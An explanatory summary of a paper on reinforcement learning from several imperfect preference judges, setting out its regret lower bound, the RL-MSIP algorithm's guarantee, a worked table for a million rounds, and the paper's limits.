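*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* assumes an ideal judge with a hidden reward and a known link, but the agent receives answers only from M imperfect judges. In each round, all of them compare the agent's trajectory with one from the reference policy. Each judge's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory may differ from the ideal judge's, but that judge's differences add up to at most ω over T rounds. For example, if a judge's probability is off by 10 percentage points in 1,000 rounds and exact in all others, ω must be at least 100.

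Regret here is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory to the reference trajectory. This can differ from a shortfall in expected reward when transitions are random, as in the lottery example.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order max(√(T/M), ω). The √(T/M) term comes from chance, and averaging the judges' answers reduces it. For the ω term, suppose the ideal judge prefers one of two actions with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½, while every imperfect judge flips a fair coin. Each judge stays within the budget, but the answers contain no information about which action is better. An agent that guesses wrong loses ω/T per round, or ω in total, however many judges it asks.

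When the agent knows the transitions and the reward is linear in d features, the RL-MSIP algorithm has regret of order d√(T/M) + dω. The table shows √(T/M) + ω for a million rounds and ω = 100:

| Judges | Part from chance | Part from deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 25 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

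Adding judges helps a lot until their number reaches about T/ω², which is 100 here. After that, the deviations dominate.

If the agent simply averages the answers, fits the reward and explores optimistically as if all errors were due to chance, its regret can reach order ω√T, which is 100,000 in this example. The bias enters the fitted reward, and a confidence set that allows only for chance errors may exclude the true reward. RL-MSIP gives less weight to rounds in which the agent was very uncertain about the comparison, because a biased answer there could shift the estimate most.

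Extra judges do not help the agent learn unknown transitions. Learning a transition model with d_P weights adds a term of order √(H²d_P³T) to the bound, and the paper's abstract omits this term. With H = 5 and d = d_P = 10, it is about 158,000 after a million rounds. The part of the bound that comes from chance is only 10,000 with a single judge, so even a thousand judges would hardly change the total.

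The agent needs an upper bound on ω to set its weights and confidence sets. If the true deviation exceeds this bound, the guarantee fails. With known transitions, assuming ω = √(T/M) is a reasonable default, since it leaves the regret at order d√(T/M) if the assumption holds.

With imperfect judges, the average loss is no longer guaranteed to go to zero unless the judges' average deviation also does. A judge who is off by 2 percentage points in every round requires ω = 20,000 over a million rounds, and the lower bound then allows a loss of order 0.02 per round, however many rounds follow. The model also counts every disagreement as an error. If two groups of people want different things from the robot, there may be no single ideal judge, and the paper leaves that case to future work.
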